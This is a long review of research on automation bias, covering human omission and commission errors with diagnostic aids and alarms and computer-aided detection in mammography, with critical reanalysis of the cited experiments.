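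Of the five students who followed the aid after a complete check, four could not correctly report the readings they had opened. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings were related. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he gave no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened. If recall were unrelated to the error, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in 10,000 experiments.

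The three students who misreported the nitrogen flow gave the value that would have been correct if the aid had been right. They may have seen what they expected, or they may have read the value correctly and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision, as may have happened with the pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire. The second explanation is less likely here because the researchers asked immediately, but they could not rule it out. People who had noticed a conflict also had more reason to remember the readings, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the groups.

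A click also does not prove that a student looked at the reading. The log records that the reading was on the screen, but the researchers did not track eye movements. A student who clicked out of habit while watching another part of the display would appear in the data as someone who had looked at the reading without registering it, even though she had not really consulted it and her error was closer to an incomplete check.

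### Three sources of commission errors

Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can make commission errors because they check incompletely, pay too little attention to what they check, or notice a contradiction and actively discount it. In the three-stage model, these correspond to a low *c*, a low *r* and a high *w*.

The experiment with 88 students allows a rough estimate of all three if we assume that everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked it fully and registered the contradiction. On that assumption, 82 of the 88 checked (*c* ≈ 0.93), 78 of those 82 registered the contradiction (*r* ≈ 0.95), and 1 of those 78 followed the aid anyway (*w* ≈ 0.01). The estimate of *w* is uncertain because it rests on one case, but its 95 percent confidence interval extends only to about 0.07.

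Estimating *w* only from people who registered the contradiction can understate the whole group's tendency to defer, but the possible understatement is limited here. Even if the other ten students who made the error had all registered the contradiction and still sided with the aid, the total doing so would be only 11 of the 88 students, or 12.5 percent.

The estimate applies to clear readings and to people who had spent hours learning what such readings meant. It supports Skitka's conclusion that people seldom discount contradicting evidence once they have taken it in. But the more noticeable gauges she proposes might not help the students who opened every necessary reading and still missed the contradiction. A display that compared the readings with the diagnosis and marked any mismatch might help them more.

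The first experiment gives much less precise information about *w*. Up to 11 of its 42 students could have noticed the contradiction and overridden it, since nobody asked them what they had seen. The timing evidence suggests that most did not, but it is an average, so a few may have.

### Practice with missed alarms and with wrong diagnoses

The findings so far concern only commission errors. Bahner and colleagues also measured omission errors and tested whether practice with one kind of failure would protect people against both.

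During practice, one group encountered ten faults, two of which the aid failed to announce. The experimenter gave feedback so that the students knew what they had missed. For the other group, the aid announced and diagnosed all ten faults correctly. Both groups heard that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. In the test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

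| Measure | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made students check more while the aid was silent and greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. It had no detectable effect on how thoroughly they checked a diagnosis or how often they followed a wrong one. The groups were small, and the 18 and 80 percent appear to represent 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. Even so, chance alone would favour the trained group this strongly in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments.

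By the second missed alarm, the groups no longer differed much, apparently because the untrained students had learned the same lesson from the first. The result for commission errors is harder to interpret because the wrong diagnosis came last, after everyone had experienced two missed alarms in the test. It therefore compares students who had experienced four missed alarms with students who had experienced two, so the similar error rates are unsurprising. The data on checking are better evidence because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test.

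Although the aid had just missed two of the previous four faults, 74 percent of the students made a commission error by accepting its next diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 report from the group, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly. An exploratory analysis found no increase in checking while the aid was silent. Each kind of practice thus affected only the corresponding kind of checking. A change in general vigilance would have affected both, although the two results come from separate experiments.

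### Separate causes or separate lessons?

Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are "independent phenomena". They cited the effects of training and the finding that people who made one type of error were no more likely to make the other.

The training results are consistent with both errors having the same cause. Students may have made both because they checked too little, while learning separately when they needed to check. They learned from missed alarms to watch the system even when no alarm sounded, and from wrong diagnoses to verify what the aid told them.

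Learning this way would also have been reasonable. A simple rule for estimating a failure rate from a few cases is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of cases before dividing. Students who had seen the aid miss two of ten faults should then have expected it to miss 3 in 12, or 25 percent, while students who had seen no misses should have expected about 8 percent. But the first group had also seen the aid make eight diagnoses, all correct, so they should have expected 10 percent of its diagnoses to be wrong, compared with 8 percent for the other group. They therefore had little more reason than the other group to check a diagnosis.

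Researchers call this ability to judge each function of a machine separately "functional specificity". People do not always show it. Bahner and colleagues cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust of one function spread to others. Distrust may spread further when people believe the functions rely on the same components. For example, a student who thought a faulty sensor caused the missed alarms would have good reason to doubt the diagnoses too.

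The lack of a link between the two errors across people is weak evidence, because only about six students avoided the commission error. Suppose one of those six (17 percent) had missed the first unannounced fault, compared with nine of the 15 students (60 percent) who made the commission error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that unlikely in about 15 of 100 experiments. The training also made a link harder to find, because it reduced omission errors in half of the students without affecting their commission errors.

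How much people checked during silence was also unrelated to how thoroughly they checked diagnoses. Both were continuous measures taken over nine faults, so this is somewhat better evidence that people do not have a single level of vigilance. It still does not show that different processes operate in the two situations.

### How long the protection lasts

The experiment with 88 students tested whether encountering a wrong diagnosis at the start of a session makes people less likely to follow another one later. Of the students who had already encountered one, 4.5 percent followed the second, compared with 20.5 percent of those encountering their first. Manzey and colleagues report that chance would produce a gap this large less than 3 times in 100. An exact test, which is better suited to so few errors, gives about 5 in 100.

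The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came immediately before the final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier wrong diagnosis | Earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Nearly all of the benefit appeared in the shorter sessions. In the longer ones, students who had experienced a wrong diagnosis opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings over the next two hours, compared with 92 percent for the others. Manzey and colleagues concluded that this persistent checking had reduced the risk of a commission error. But the two groups made two and three such errors, so there is little sign that the extra checking prevented any. The protection may have faded even though students kept opening the readings, which would fit the idea that people can check out of routine without paying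 attention. With so few errors, the difference between short and long sessions could also be due to chance.

Trust fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but checking remained high throughout. People's stated trust is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they check.

### One attentional process for both errors?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey drew on the group's earlier experiments to propose a model that attributes both errors mainly to reduced attention. An operator may make an omission error if she pays less attention to the system while the aid is silent, and a commission error if she pays less attention to the evidence behind a recommendation, either leaving readings unopened or taking in too little of what she opens.

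On this account, the person, the situation and the automation all influence how much attention people withdraw. In the review, Jovchevski and colleagues list some of these factors, including workload, time pressure, who is accountable for the task, and whether the aid recommends a specific action or only supports analysis.

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops that could change operators' attention over time. In the first, each correct recommendation increases an operator's trust in the aid, so she puts less effort into checking it. As long as the aid is right, this has no bad consequences, which encourages her to check even less. Other researchers call a similar process "learned carelessness". In the second, a failure of the aid reduces her trust and increases her checking. Manzey and colleagues expected this loop to have the stronger effect.

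The evidence is better for the second loop than for the first, because one wrong diagnosis increased checking but correct diagnoses did not steadily reduce it. Checking of necessary readings did not decline significantly over the session in either experiment, and students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more commission errors than those who had seen five. The first loop may need longer to develop. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually take months or years in real workplaces, while their sessions lasted a few hours.

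The model accounts well for the commission errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment, ten had either checked incompletely or failed to report what they had opened. But according to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 2010 review noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the evidence too little weight or neglect it in some further way. Manzey and colleagues, who answered part of this question, describe the model as covering "at least most kinds of automation bias", so it may not cover people who knowingly side with the aid.

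It is less clear whether one attentional process can explain both errors. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues counts against a single level of attention to all the aid's failures, because practice with missed alarms changed checking in only one situation. The experiment is compatible with a model in which people withdraw attention in a similar way but separately for each function of the aid. That version makes weaker predictions, since people prone to one error need not be prone to the other, and training against one need not reduce the other. It still predicts that anything that reduces attention to the whole system, such as an extra task, will increase both errors. None of these AutoCAMS experiments varied workload and measured both errors, so they did not test that prediction.

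### How many people knowingly overrode the evidence?

Jovchevski and colleagues link weak automation bias, where operators don't consult the evidence, to negligence, and strong automation bias, where they know the evidence but override it, to deference. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how this distinction applies to actual errors.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six come closest to the weak form of automation bias. They fit one description of it less well, because Jovchevski and colleagues also define weak bias as a failure to attempt verification, and a student who opened two of the three necessary readings had attempted it. One student clearly showed the strong form. The other four fit neither form, because they had opened the evidence but apparently did not know that it contradicted the aid.

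These four students did not defer to the aid over evidence they had understood, so it would be wrong to blame them for surrendering their judgment to it. Negligence is a better description if they could have paid more attention, but they had opened everything the task required, so a supervisor who inspected only the log would have found nothing wrong with their checking.

In the three experiments in the first table, only one of the 46 people who made commission errors demonstrably showed the strong form. The number would be about 15 if everyone who checked fully also noticed the contradiction, except the four whose answers suggest they didn't. Given the timing evidence from the first experiment, the true number is probably much closer to one.

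Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that strong bias may hardly exist, because people who side with a system against their own judgment may be unsure of themselves and so be deferring rationally. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities and limits warrant, however confident the person feels. This is a good reply when the person knows that the system is weak on the case at hand, as in their example of a loan officer whose AI tool has data on too few applicants with irregular incomes. It is less convincing in general, because whether someone should defer also depends on her own accuracy, and her confidence is often her best guide to that.

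The trust experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, in which people had to predict whether another player would cooperate, is cited as evidence of strong bias in practice. Among participants who had judged that the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, only one student in 78 knowingly followed a wrong diagnosis. The difference is probably due to the quality of the evidence. The players had to infer a stranger's next move from a few past choices, so they could believe that the AI knew better, whereas the students could see that the nitrogen flow was clearly too low for the diagnosis to be right.

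## Missing advice against wrong advice, and missed alarms against false alarms

Omission and commission errors are hard to compare fairly if people expect one kind of failure more than the other. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, for example, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis after it had missed two faults, so everyone had some reason to be on guard by then. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, objected that earlier comparisons of missing and incorrect advice had confounded the type of error with how much people expected it. If an aid has often failed to give advice but has never given bad advice, people may cope better with missing advice because they have learned to expect it.

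They removed this difference by studying only the aid's first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control system, a task similar to AutoCAMS. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then failed unexpectedly. It gave one group no advice ("gone") and another group wrong advice ("wrong"). A control group worked without an aid throughout.

While the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and lowered workload. Missing advice and wrong advice both worsened all three, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias. They concluded that wrong advice is the more serious problem and recommended that an aid indicate when its advice is less certain.

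The comparison applies to people who are surprised by the aid's failure. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) explained that people respond especially badly to an aid's first failure because they do not expect it at all. The gap between missing and wrong advice could be smaller or larger among people who have already seen the aid fail in both ways.

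### An absent aid and a silent one

A missing diagnosis is easier to notice than automation that silently fails to carry out a pilot's heading change. A person who expects a diagnosis and sees none can tell that the aid has failed, and she probably also knows that there is a fault to diagnose. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool*, describe a similar process control system that signals a fault even when the operator has to diagnose it by hand.

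Sebok and colleagues' model, which NASA commissioned to predict astronauts' performance, treats the visibility of a failure as a separate factor. It adds a penalty if a display keeps showing bad data from a broken sensor, but not if the display goes blank or a large X covers it. They based this penalty partly on the finding that people followed incorrect but plausible guidance in the 2015 experiment. On this reading, wrong advice did more harm than missing advice partly because nothing marked it as a failure. But the advice in the experiment was either visibly missing or wrong with no sign of failure, so the results cannot show how much harm missing advice would do if people couldn't see that it was missing.

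In Skitka's flight task, the automated aid did sometimes omit advice without any sign that it was missing. There too, students erred more often when the aid gave a wrong directive than when it gave none, although they met both failures repeatedly.

Complacency also probably does not explain why people perform worse when advice is missing. Even a fully attentive person takes longer to work out a diagnosis than to read one. In his talk, Wickens lists three reasons why people cope poorly when automation fails: they do not notice the failure, they have lost track of what the system is doing, or their manual skills have declined. He uses "complacency" only for the failure to monitor that leads people to miss the failure. If people noticed at once that their advice was missing, the other two reasons are more likely to explain their errors.

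An earlier experiment from the same group gives some support to this view. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) used different instructions to make one group of participants more engaged and accountable. Diagnosis suffered when the diagnostic aid first failed, but the two groups differed in few respects. If complacency were the cause, making people more attentive should have helped. But the instructions may have been too weak to change how closely people watched, since some kinds of accountability did reduce both kinds of error in the flight task.

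Comparing people whose aid has gone with people given wrong advice is more informative about commission errors. Suppose that unaided people diagnose 90 percent of faults correctly, people whose aid has gone diagnose 80 percent, and people given wrong advice diagnose 50 percent. The first drop, of 10 points, comes from having depended on an aid, through surprise or lack of practice. The further drop of 30 points comes from the advice itself, which led people to answers that many of them would have avoided with no advice. The result does not show whether they failed to check the advice, overlooked the evidence against it or discounted that evidence.

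Wickens's talk also describes research in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft into conflict with another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, and the wrong recommendation harmed this group's performance much less. This would be expected if people follow wrong advice because the contradicting evidence is hard to find or take in. But better evidence also gives people a better reason to overrule an aid, so participants without the display may still have discounted the evidence they had.

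### What alarms do to people who use them

An alarm can also fail in two ways, but its errors differ from those of its user. If an alarm misses a fire, the user commits an omission error only if she also fails to notice the fire. If the alarm is false, she can avoid a commission error by checking and ignoring it. Johnson, in *Type of automation failure*, accordingly describes misses and false alarms as corresponding to "potential" operator errors.

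Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, drew the distinction between compliance and reliance in papers published in 2001 and 2004. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, illustrates it with a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it goes off are complying, and people who stay inside while it is quiet are relying on it.

Designers can make most alarms more or less sensitive. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer problems but sounds more often when there is no problem. Frequent false alarms should reduce compliance because they make each alert less informative, and frequent misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring. Engineers use predictive values to measure how trustworthy alerts and silences are. Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* defines these values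 as the share of alerts that are correct and the share of silences that are correct.

If false alarms change only compliance and misses change only reliance, researchers usually infer that the two responses depend on separate processes, perhaps trust in alerts and trust that silence means nothing is wrong. If false alarms also reduce reliance, that suggests both responses depend on something shared, such as general trust in the system.

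Spillover would also affect the user's errors. A person who no longer trusts an alarm's silence will watch the independent evidence more closely and so catch more of the problems that the alarm misses. False alarms could then protect her from omission errors as well as commission errors, but they would also give her more work.

### False alarms that affected both responses

Some early evidence of spillover came from simulated flights of uncrewed aircraft. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while an alarm monitored the aircraft's systems. Frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the system gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect expected only from frequent misses. But people encountered just two or three errors of the more common type in these experiments, too few for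 firm conclusions.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tried to improve on earlier work. They published the study in a journal the following year. They assigned 32 students to four groups. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately difficult to read. At the start of each 30-second trial, the gauge received a new target value and a new safe range, so the student had to calculate whether the needle had left the range. In half of the trials, the needle left the range 5 to 12 seconds after the start and stayed out until the student pressed a key or the trial ended. The screen then flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

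One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60 percent of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The miss-prone alarm never sounded in a safe trial but sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told the students which type of error to expect.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
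|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure the alarm announced | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy in detecting failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| False alarms followed | – | – | 35% | – |
| Unannounced failures missed | – | – | – | 5% |
| Failures reported when the alarm was silent and the gauge safe | – | 7% | 8% | 18% |

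(The text of the paper gives the first two tracking figures the other way round. But a lower error is better, and it describes the perfect alarm as an improvement, so the labels were probably swapped.)

Misses affected only one of the two responses, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm tracked the target worse, apparently because they were watching the gauge, but they responded to alerts as quickly as students with a perfect alarm. Both groups responded in about 0.4 seconds, too quickly to have done the calculation first. False alarms affected both responses. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true one, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. They also tracked poorly before any alarm had sounded, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they had no need to look at the gauge until it sounded.

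Dixon and colleagues offered three explanations for the poor tracking. Frequent sounds may have disrupted the students' attention. False alarms may have been so noticeable and annoying that students stopped trusting the alarm altogether. Students may also have looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alert more quickly. The researchers doubted this last explanation because students who had false alarms responded slowly.

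The slow responses are weak evidence against early looking, because these students had to verify their alerts and students with the other two alarms did not. They might have been even slower if they had not looked early. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and only 40 of those alerts (56 percent) were correct. A student could therefore be almost sure that she would soon have to check the gauge, and it was sensible to learn the new target value and safe range she would need in advance. Doing so would have looked like reduced reliance on the alarm in the tracking data, even if she trusted its silence completely.

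Loss of reliance also can't easily explain the size of the effect. Students who stop relying on an alarm's silence have to watch the gauge as much as students with no alarm, so their tracking error should rise to about 131. With false alarms, it reached 243. Either these students watched the gauge more than students with no alarm did, or the alarms disrupted their tracking in some other way. With eight students in each group, part of the gap may also be due to chance.

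Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent. They also cautioned that a single dissociation does not rule out a model in which one process underlies both.

### The students' own errors

The last three rows of the table are discussed less often, although they are more directly relevant to automation bias. The students made commission errors on 35 percent of false alarms but omission errors on only 5 percent of missed failures. Dixon and colleagues inferred that people monitored the gauge when the alarm was prone to misses more than they verified alerts when it was prone to false alarms.

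The low omission rate is about what the students would have achieved alone. With a *d′* of 3.03, an unaided person who favoured neither answer would miss about 6 percent of failures. The commission rate is much harder to justify, because an ideal user with equally good evidence who knew that 56 percent of alerts were correct would have followed only about 7 percent of the false alarms.

Some of the excess may reflect action bias, a general readiness to press the key. Students with the miss-prone alarm reported a failure in 18 percent of the trials in which the alarm was silent and the gauge was safe. When their alarm was silent, the chance of a failure was 44 percent, not much lower than the 56 percent after an alert from the false-alarm-prone version. Yet students responded needlessly about twice as often after the alert (35 percent against 18), while they reported real failures about as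 often (93 percent after the alert and 95 percent after silence). Action bias could explain the 18 percent, but not why needless responses were more common after the alert.

Too little checking could explain this difference. A student who distrusted her alarm's silence had been watching the needle throughout the trial, whereas one who waited for an alert had to read a difficult gauge quickly once it sounded. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two alarms went to different students and the researchers did not test it. The experiment also cannot show whether false alarms protect people from omission errors, because students with the false-alarm-prone version never had a chance to make one.

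### Are false alarms special, or just noticeable?

False alarms are hard to overlook, but users may never notice a missed problem. If this difference explains the spillover, the spillover should shrink when both errors are equally noticeable. Rice and McCarley tested this in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011), where people searched for targets with an automated aid. False alarms again reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. This asymmetry was smaller when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages.

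Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate the asymmetry in simulated baggage screening. They used points to encourage some participants to report targets freely and others to report them conservatively, because people might use an aid more when its leaning matches their own. Participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, whatever their own leaning. But neither speed nor accuracy showed a general asymmetry between the two types of error.

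These results make it less likely that false alarms are inherently more damaging. But salience does not fully explain the results of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, because the students knew from the start which error their alarm would make, and the coloured flash after each trial showed them if they had missed something.

Wiczorek and Meyer considered another possibility, that people are reluctant to rely on silence because they fear missing something important. Their 72 students saw a blurred picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3. After a cue from the system, a student could answer at once or give up two points to see the picture again for three seconds. In one version of the system, both types of cue were right 80 percent of the time. In the false-alarm-prone version, only 60 percent of the "target" cues were right, and in the miss-prone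 version, only 60 percent of the "no target" cues were. The researchers described the task to half of the students as cancer screening and to the rest as sorting two types of tissue.

In the cancer version, students with the false-alarm-prone system often re-checked after both cues, as spillover would predict. In the tissue version, they re-checked much less often. Overall, students re-checked more after "no target" cues than after "target" cues, even when both were equally reliable. They lost ten points for either a miss or a false alarm, so the scoring gave them no reason to fear misses more. Wiczorek and Meyer took the difference in re-checking as support for an aversion to omission errors.

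A simpler explanation may be the picture itself. A student who spots a 3 can stop searching, but confirming that there is no 3 means examining all nine digits, which is difficult in one second. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the description of the pattern suggests. The effect of risk differed significantly between the systems and between the two cues, but the systems did not differ significantly in which cue people re-checked. The experiment therefore shows that the stakes can change how much people check with a false-alarm-prone system, but it does not establish that false alarms spill over while misses do not.

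### Selective effects, and the role of trust

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that more false alarms lowered compliance but not reliance, and more misses lowered reliance but not compliance. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored a second task. Each person used a 90 percent reliable system and a 60 percent reliable one, both prone to the same type of error. Half the participants were in a high-risk group.

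The researchers also asked people how much they trusted the system, and used a mediation analysis to test whether trust could explain these effects. This kind of analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here from the system's errors to trust and from trust to behaviour. Trust appeared to explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured trust playing no such role in the effect of misses on reliance.

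This counts against the theory that compliance is trust in alerts and reliance is trust in silence. Chancey and colleagues argued that trust guides behaviour only when people face a noticeable choice and some risk. Silence, unlike an alert, does not force a choice, so people may carry on without considering whether they trust it. That would fit the view that omission errors are failures to watch, in which the person never judges the aid.

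However, Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, reports that false alarms were linked to reliance through people's trust in how the system worked, but only in the high-risk group. Wiczorek and Meyer found something similar, in that false alarms led to widespread re-checking only when the task was presented as cancer screening. Such an indirect link can exist without a detectable overall effect if it is weak or if something else offsets it. Mediation analyses share a weakness with Skitka's questionnaires. The researchers controlled the alarms but not the trust, and someone who has begun to ignore alerts for other reasons may report less trust as a result.

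In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) addressed both salience and trust. They had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. According to slides by Yamani, a co-author, the aid was either perfect or 70 percent reliable, and the unreliable versions included one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. Both error types reduced trust by similar amounts. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid. Trust again accounted for the effects on compliance but not for those on reliance.

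Two aids that people trusted equally did not produce equal compliance and equal reliance, so general trust cannot be the only influence on these responses. But the comparison does not rule out that misses also reduced compliance, or that false alarms also reduced reliance. For example, people might comply with 95 percent of a perfect aid's alerts, 80 percent of a miss-prone aid's and 60 percent of a false-alarm-prone aid's. Misses would then reduce compliance by 15 points, even though compliance would be higher with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one. Only a comparison with the perfect aid can show whether this kind of spillover occurs.

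Yamani's measure also has a problem. It defines compliance as how often people agree with the aid when it gives a signal, and reliance as how often they agree when it gives none. If these rates include the aid's mistakes, they depend on how often the aid is right as well as on how people treat it. Suppose that 50 of 100 situations require action, and that a person ignores the aid and always judges correctly. An aid that is 70 percent reliable and makes only false alarms will alert her 80 times. She will agree with about 63 percent of the alerts (the 50 correct ones) and with all 20 silences. If the aid only misses, she will agree with all 20 alerts and about 63 percent of the 80 silences. The results will show selective effects, with false alarms reducing only compliance and misses reducing only reliance, even though neither aid influences her.

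Researchers can avoid this by analysing cases where the aid was right separately from cases where it was wrong, as Dixon and colleagues did, or by measuring response times and where people look. People can make omission and commission errors only when the aid is wrong.

### Two processes or two facts?

Even if false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance, this would not require two mental processes. As with practice in AutoCAMS, people may be learning two separate facts. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever she makes toast, but has never missed a fire, has good reason to ignore many of its alerts and to sleep soundly while it is quiet. An ideal user would show a complete double dissociation between compliance and reliance, because she cannot infer how accurate the detector's silence is from how accurate its alerts are.

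Spillover is more surprising for an ideal user, and so more revealing, but it may not come from distrust. Preparing for the next alert or being distracted would also produce it. The best evidence for shared distrust comes from people who use more than one device. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone made people trust a perfectly reliable one less and use it less. Neither looking at a gauge early nor confusion about what silence means can easily explain lower trust in a different machine, although the extra work caused by the bad drone may explain some of the change in use. People may also have reasonably assumed that two drones in the same system were likely to share faults.

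## Computer prompts and AI ratings in medical image reading

The gauges in Skitka's flight task were always right, and the readings in AutoCAMS clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. But a medical image can be ambiguous even to an expert who studies it carefully. A radiologist therefore has more reason to give weight to an aid, and researchers find it harder to tell whether she failed to look, failed to notice, or trusted the aid over what she saw.

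In breast screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images (mammograms) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas that might show cancer. Its designers intended these marks, called prompts, only to draw attention to features readers might overlook, and left readers to judge how suspicious a feature is. A reader makes an omission error by failing to recall a woman because CAD did not prompt her cancer, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt.

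### Cancers without a prompt

In a large British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). On average, the aid did not significantly change how many cancers or healthy women they recalled. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the aid had missed, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the aid had missed 20 of them, marking only the wrong areas in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the aid. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the aid.

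| Type of case | Recalled without the aid | Recalled with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, false prompts | 13% | 8% |
| No cancer, no prompts | 12% | 6% |

Readers with the aid detected fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Readers who could see false prompts on healthy women's images recalled slightly fewer of those women than readers who could not, so there was no sign of commission errors. However, the researchers had not designed the study to test false prompts.

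Readers with the aid also recalled fewer cases of every other type, including cancers that the aid had marked correctly. A correct prompt should not make a reader less likely to recall a cancer, so the two groups may have differed in how readily they recalled patients in general. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with the aid included 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while the other included six of each.

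In a rough signal detection analysis, the group with the aid behaved as if its cutoff for recalling a woman were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations stricter for four of the five types of case, and 0.7 stricter for unmarked cancers. A general difference of 0.35 alone would have lowered detection of unmarked cancers from 46 to about 33 percent, so about half of the fall may have had nothing to do with the missing prompts.

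Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers, including four of the unmarked ones, were probably invisible on the images. Without those six, readers detected 54 percent of the remaining unmarked cancers on their own and 33 percent with the aid. These figures imply that unaided readers had recalled the women with the four invisible unmarked cancers about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for readers with the aid. If the cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers must have recalled these women because of some other feature, and the readers with the aid were less willing to do so. Overlooking the cancers therefore can't explain that part of the gap.

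### What prompts did to individual judgments

The original trial allows a fairer comparison, because the same readers judged every case with and without the aid's prompts, in random order. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the readers' paper reports, which showed where readers had marked each image and how suspicious they thought each marked area was. They analysed 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when readers could see the prompts.

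| Feature of the image | Reader marked it | Reader rated it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancer, not correctly prompted | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| Not cancer, falsely prompted | +12.3 | +4.9 |

Missing prompts and false prompts both misled readers, but false prompts produced larger changes. More than half of the 12.3-point increase, however, came from marks with a low suspicion rating, which would not normally lead to a recall. Readers who notice a harmless feature may not record it unless a prompt draws attention to it, so some of the extra marks may not reflect a change of opinion.

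The final decisions show even less effect. Readers sometimes recalled a woman with cancer because of a feature that was not the cancer. They did this 196 times without the aid and 196 times with it. Because all these women had cancer, the figures do not directly show how false prompts affect healthy women, but the trial as a whole found no significant change in recalls of healthy women either. False prompts apparently led readers to consider more features without causing many commission errors.

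The reanalysis confirms that readers made more omission errors when the aid left a cancer unprompted, but the effect was much smaller than in the 2004 study. The difference may come partly from the choice of cases, since the 2004 set contained many more cancers that were hard to see, and partly from the 2004 study's comparison of two different groups.

### Why a blank image reassures

Readers in the original trial had good reason to treat a blank image as evidence against cancer. The ranges Alberdi and colleagues give for the trial's three sets of cases imply that the aid put at least one mark on about 92 percent of the cancers and about 79 percent of the healthy cases. A mark therefore multiplied the odds of cancer by only about 1.2 (0.92/0.79), while a blank image multiplied them by about 0.4 (0.08/0.21). Readers who paid attention to the aid's record would have learned that a blank image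 was stronger evidence than a mark.

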